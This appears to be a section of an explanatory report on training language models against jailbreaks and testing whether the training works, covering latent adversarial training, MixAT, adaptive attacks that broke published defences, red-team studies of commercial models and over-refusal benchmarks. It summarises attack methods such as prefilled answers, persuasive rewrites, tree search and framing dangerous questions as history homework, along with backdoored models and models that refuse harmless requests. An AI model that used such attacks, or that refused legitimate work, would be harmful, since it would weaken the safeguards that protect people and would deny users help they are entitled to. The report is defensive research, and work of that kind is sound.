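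Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason why this protection carries over to text. In a simplified transformer, they prove an upper limit on the error that attacks on the input can cause, and the limit falls as the perturbations used in training grow. In the Gemma experiments, large perturbations increased robustness but lowered MMLU scores.

For latent training, the researchers perturbed the embeddings and four layers of Llama 3 8B, then compared the result with ordinary refusal training on the same data. In attacks that use "prefilled answers", the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

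| Training | PAIR | Prefilled answers | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The perturbed version was safer against all three attacks, even though none of its training data came from them. The model also answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. But the researchers could still bypass its refusals by presenting a dangerous question as history schoolwork, which is similar to asking it in the past tense.

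Latent training also helped with backdoors, even when the researchers didn't know the trigger. Preference training alone did little in five models with planted backdoors. In one of them, the average safety score on prompts with the trigger rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after preference training, and to 2.7 when the researchers added latent perturbations. The researchers used different backdoors from those in *Sleeper Agents* and knew roughly what kind of harmful answer to train against, so *Latent Adversarial Training* overstates the result when it calls this a solution to the *Sleeper Agents* problem.

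Tests by another team were less favourable. *MixAT* measured a 20% success rate for PAIR against a published Llama 3 8B model with latent training. For 40% of requests, at least one attack worked. The model answered only 63.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 98% for the original model.

Training Llama 3 8B with embedding perturbations cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests, slightly more than the 67.5% before training. Although this method doesn't depend on particular phrases, it can't guarantee protection against a rewritten request.

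### Combining several kinds of attack

*MixAT* addresses this by rewriting a harmful request, then perturbing the embeddings of the rewritten version, so that training can cover the area around many wordings of the request. The table compares versions of Zephyr-7B. The last column shows how many harmless XSTest prompts each model answered.

| Training attacks | GCG | Persuasive rewrites | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless prompts answered |
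|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewrites | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewrites and perturbations in separate batches | 10.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Perturbed rewrites (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

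Varied training accounts for most of the improvement. With either rewrites or perturbations alone, at least one attack succeeded on 70% or more of requests. Alternating between the two reduced that share to 22.5%, and combining them in the same example reduced it further and caused fewer needless refusals. Adding GCG suffixes halved the remaining share, but training took eight times as much compute and the model refused more harmless prompts. All the versions started from Zephyr-7B, so these results are more direct evidence for varied training than a comparison between different models would be.

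Hu and colleagues try to widen the range of prompts automatically. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, works backwards from a harmful answer to prompts that could have led to it. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, including before the answer. For each of 100 harmful tasks, the model generated 1,000 prompts, and the researchers kept the 16 that worked best against the defender. They then trained on these prompts with perturbed embeddings.

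The generated prompts were more varied than GCG's suffixes and more likely to work on other models. Hu and colleagues report considerably better robustness than earlier methods achieved with fixed datasets. One of their test attacks used the same generation technique as the training data, so resisting it is weaker evidence of general protection.

The researchers also prove that the loss on real prompts and the loss on generated prompts differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ limits the average distance between the real and generated prompt distributions. With $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the two losses can differ by at most 1. But nobody knows the true distribution of prompts, so developers can't easily measure $\varepsilon$. The proof also covers all the prompts the generator can produce, whereas training used 1,600 that the researchers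 had selected for their success.

Replaying old attacks helped in Safety Self-Play, but replay can't supply tactics that the search never found, and repeating a small fixed set too often could cause overfitting. Developers who use replay therefore still need new attacks, preferably from a search method that works differently.

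## Testing whether the model became safer

A different search method is also useful after training. Developers can test the model first on the attacks it was trained on, then on attacks that are less and less similar to them. This shows how far the protection extends, and is more informative than rerunning only the training attacks, which most trained models would pass.

### The tests in order

1. Replay the training attacks. Developers send the new model the attacks it trained on, several times each, because its answers vary. This takes little compute. If many attacks still work, the training failed and the later tests can wait.
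2. Try new attacks from the same families. These apply familiar tactics to harmful requests that were not in the training data. A much higher success rate than in the first test suggests that the model memorised particular prompts.
3. Try held-out families. Developers choose these before training and don't use the results to pick between versions of the model. Skye and Eam, for example, ran their final set of questions only after their agent had committed to one candidate.
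4. Run a fresh search against the new model. The attacker starts again and adjusts its attacks to the new model's answers. Developers run the same search on the original model, with the same budget, to have something to compare the result with.
5. Send harmless requests, including benign look-alikes, and count the refusals.
6. Measure general ability with tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

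Many standard attack sets contain only single prompts, so longer conversations need a separate test. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents' best methods also did well in an audit that used simulated multi-turn conversations.

The table shows invented results for a model trained on role-play, persuasion and encoding attacks.

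| Test (invented figures) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed training attacks that succeed | 96% | 0.5% |
| New attacks from the same families that succeed | 60% | 3% |
| Attacks from held-out families that succeed | 50% | 34% |
| Requests broken by a fresh search | 90% | 72% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 6% | 15% |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 70% | 69% |

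Attack success falls by more than 99% in the first row and by nearly as much in the second. The second result suggests that the model did more than memorise prompts. But attacks from held-out families still work about two thirds as often as before, and a fresh search still finds a working attack for most requests. A developer who reported only the first two rows would greatly overstate the improvement. The model also refuses more than twice as many harmless look-alikes as before, which might account for some of the gain on held-out families.

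Measuring improvement also requires the original model's results. The replayed attacks succeed against that model 96% of the time because developers selected them for having worked, while the new attacks include some that never worked on any model. A 34% success rate on held-out families would show little improvement if the original rate had been 35%.

### Why the fresh search matters

The first three tests use only attacks that people wrote or programs found by looking for weaknesses in earlier models, but a real attacker can look for weaknesses in the new one. In *Rainbow Teaming* and SEAS, a new search or a newly trained attacker succeeded far more often than the fixed test attacks did.

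In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Nasr and colleagues used versions of an existing attack loop, in which an attacker proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the most promising to write the next batch. The versions were based on gradients, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

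Three of the defences relied on training. All three failed.

| Trained defence | Designed against | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injections | Search | 96% |

A fixed test can make a model look much safer than it is. The standard attacks in AgentDojo, a test for AI agents that use tools, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. In the same setting, attacks found by the search succeeded 96% of the time.

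Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on weak or precomputed attacks doesn't generalise. They point to image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when the search for attacks ran inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered. This is strong evidence against relying on a single batch of stored attacks, but weaker evidence about co-training, because none of the three defences trained against an attacker that kept learning.

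The experiment tested whether each defence could be broken, so the attackers had plenty of compute. The rates therefore don't show how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using them to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

### What the search should include

A fresh search with a weak attacker reveals little about whether the model became safer, so a report should state what access and information the attacker had and how many attempts it made. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: the model's weights, its output probabilities, or only its answers. Developers have the weights of their own models, so they can run searches that most outsiders can't.

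Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, detects prompt injections by running the model a second time with a different task and comparing its actions across the two runs. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with full details of the method and its code. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, because such details tend to leak.

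People still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed. AI agents can now also improve the search methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed attack algorithms that broke a model trained against prompt injection.

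### Adaptive attacks on current commercial models

HackAgent is an open-source program that runs an attacker model against a target and records the results. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026) used it to test two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Static disguises, which change a request in a fixed way without reacting to the model's answers, almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search succeeded on at least 11% of the requests to Opus 4.8.

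A later version of the study, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and a stricter panel of judges. An answer counts as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agree. The earlier panel took a majority vote of three, but one judge rated nearly every answer it reviewed as harmful, so only one more vote was needed for a majority. Under the new rule, the highest rate for Opus 4.8 is 8.5%.

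| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first and last rows aren't directly comparable because they count attempts differently. Franco tried six disguises on each request and counted each disguise as an attempt, whereas a whole tree search, with all its rewrites, counts as one. Even if each of the 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 had worked on a different request, they would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests, far below the 8.5% for tree search, so adapting the attack does help.

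Most successes came within the first one or two rounds of rewriting. Further rounds added few, which suggests that an attacker with spare compute would do better to switch methods.

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst on the two attacks that Franco ran against all three models. The attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. However, the tests of Fable 5.1 used a newer attacker model, which may account for part of the increase. Success rates were also much higher than these averages in some cases. One persuasive rewrite succeeded on 45.6% of the requests about psychological manipulation that Franco sent to Fable 5.1.

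Franco attacked the models as customers use them, so the results reflect the combined effect of safety training and any filters, and can't isolate how much of the protection came from training on discovered jailbreaks. They show that a developer can't assume a new version is at least as safe as the last.

### Replay and fresh search compared

On November 13, 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on Claude. Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions that probe a target and adapt to its answers. Anthropic used it to evaluate successive versions of filters that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. The experiment allows an unusually clear comparison between replaying earlier attacks and searching for new ones, but it doesn't show how well safety fine-tuning works, because the filters are separate from the model they protect. The Chinese technology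 outlet 智东西 reported the results in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier filters | Later filters |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the filters missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

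The "requests needed" are those it took for half of Anvil's sessions to extract a substantial part of the hidden reasoning.

Misses on replayed attacks fell by a factor of nearly 80, while the fresh search needed only about three times as many requests. The two measures have different units, so the factors aren't directly comparable. But Anvil could still get through, even though the first row alone might make the problem look almost solved. At one cent per request, the cost for Opus 5.5 would have risen from about $26 to $90, which might discourage a casual user but not a determined attacker.

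The results from real traffic are more encouraging, probably because few users search as persistently as Anvil. Anthropic changed other safeguards during the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the filters. Developers can use replay to check whether known attacks still work, a fresh search to see what a capable attacker could do, and traffic to see what current users manage to do.

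Counting the requests needed to break a model can also show progress that the success rate misses. If a search is allowed enough requests to break both versions of a model every time, the success rate stays at 100% even if the second version takes ten times as many requests to break.

Anvil's other results show how much the choice of attacker matters. Anvil got past the safeguards on 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's best earlier system did so on 75 with a similar budget. A test with the older system would have missed at least 43 weaknesses. But Anvil also missed some strategies that human testers found. Claude sorted attacks on Anthropic's biology filters into 54 strategies, of which 30 came from both Anvil and human testers, 18 only from human testers and six only from Anvil.

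A full search for every small update would be slow, so Anthropic built a set of 79 sessions for evaluating the reasoning filters. Each session starts Anvil with a task and a strategy that had worked before. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the filters in the same order. The shortcut is useful during development, but it is less likely to find new strategies because it starts from known ones.

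### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose a fresh search makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of success, the probability of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

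Even if 300 attacks in a row fail, the true success rate could be close to 1%. After $n$ failures in a row, the rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so showing that it is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 failures in a row.

Many jailbreak tests are small. The success rates in *MixAT* are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be in a test of 40 requests. Even if none of 40 requests succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 7%, so a 0% in its tables is weaker evidence than it looks.

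Small probabilities also add up over many attempts. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 0.05% of the time. If an attacker made 1,000 independent attempts, each with that probability, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 0.39$$

or 39%. After 5,000 attempts it would be 92%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure could be much lower or much higher. It could be lower because weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in 0.5% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is still 0.05%, but 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario now have only about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who knows which scenarios are weak needs only about ten attempts on average to succeed.

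The chance could also be higher than 39%, because an attacker who reads each refusal and changes the next attempt may become more likely to succeed as the search goes on. The average success rate from one series of attempts doesn't reflect this, so it is better to run complete searches and report how many succeed within 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

The same problem affects the first calculation. If the 300 failed attempts were near-copies of one role play, they might provide little more evidence than a single attempt. Even 300 very different failed attempts put an upper limit only on the success rate of the attacker that made them, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

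### Testing for over-refusal

A model that refuses every request would pass the first four tests perfectly. Two common tests detect less extreme versions of this problem.

XSTest contains 250 harmless questions, written by hand, that resemble harmful ones. Some use a dangerous-sounding word in a harmless sense, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. The test also contains 200 harmful questions, so a model can't do well on the whole test by answering everything. The test's small size limits its precision. For example, the two-point drop in compliance after AdvGRPO training with the larger attacker is a difference of only five harmless questions.

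OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts and a harder subset of about 1,000. Language models wrote harmful requests, rewrote them to remove the harm and checked the results. This produces far more prompts than people could write, but some labels are likely wrong. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts, for the same reason XSTest does.

Neither test consists mainly of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. A model trained on discovered attacks may learn to refuse any elaborate role play and still answer XSTest's short questions. Developers therefore also need to test with harmless prompts that resemble their own training attacks, such as the adversarial benign prompts in WildJailbreak.

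Refusal rates on these tests are higher than in ordinary use, because most people's requests don't look suspicious. Developers of widely used models can also measure refusals in real traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter that withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but refused too much. An updated version was similarly robust in automated tests and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. A later system, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of live traffic. At ten million requests a day, the updated version would add 38,000 refusals, and the later system would refuse 5,000 requests. Better design can reduce over-refusal while keeping most of the protection, at least for filters.

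For a given design, developers usually have to trade safety against usefulness. Suppose a new search finds jailbreaks that work on one version of a model for 72% of harmful requests, and that version refuses 15% of harmless look-alikes. For a second version, the figures are 60% and 30%. The second version is safer but less useful. Testing can't settle which is better, because that depends on how much harm a successful attack could do and how much the refusals would hinder legitimate users. Developers can set a limit on refusals, as ReSI does, but they should set it before seeing the results. A version is clearly an improvement only if it does better on one measure and no worse on the other.

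### Checking general ability

The last test also needs enough questions. A model that answers 70% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a real loss of that size could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the two models question by question gives a more precise result than comparing their totals, because both answer the same easy and hard questions.

Developers should test the model on several kinds of task, because multiple-choice scores alone can fail to reveal serious damage, as happened with R2D2. Tasks that involve following instructions or writing longer answers are closer to what users ask for, and a model that has started refusing too much is more likely to fail them.
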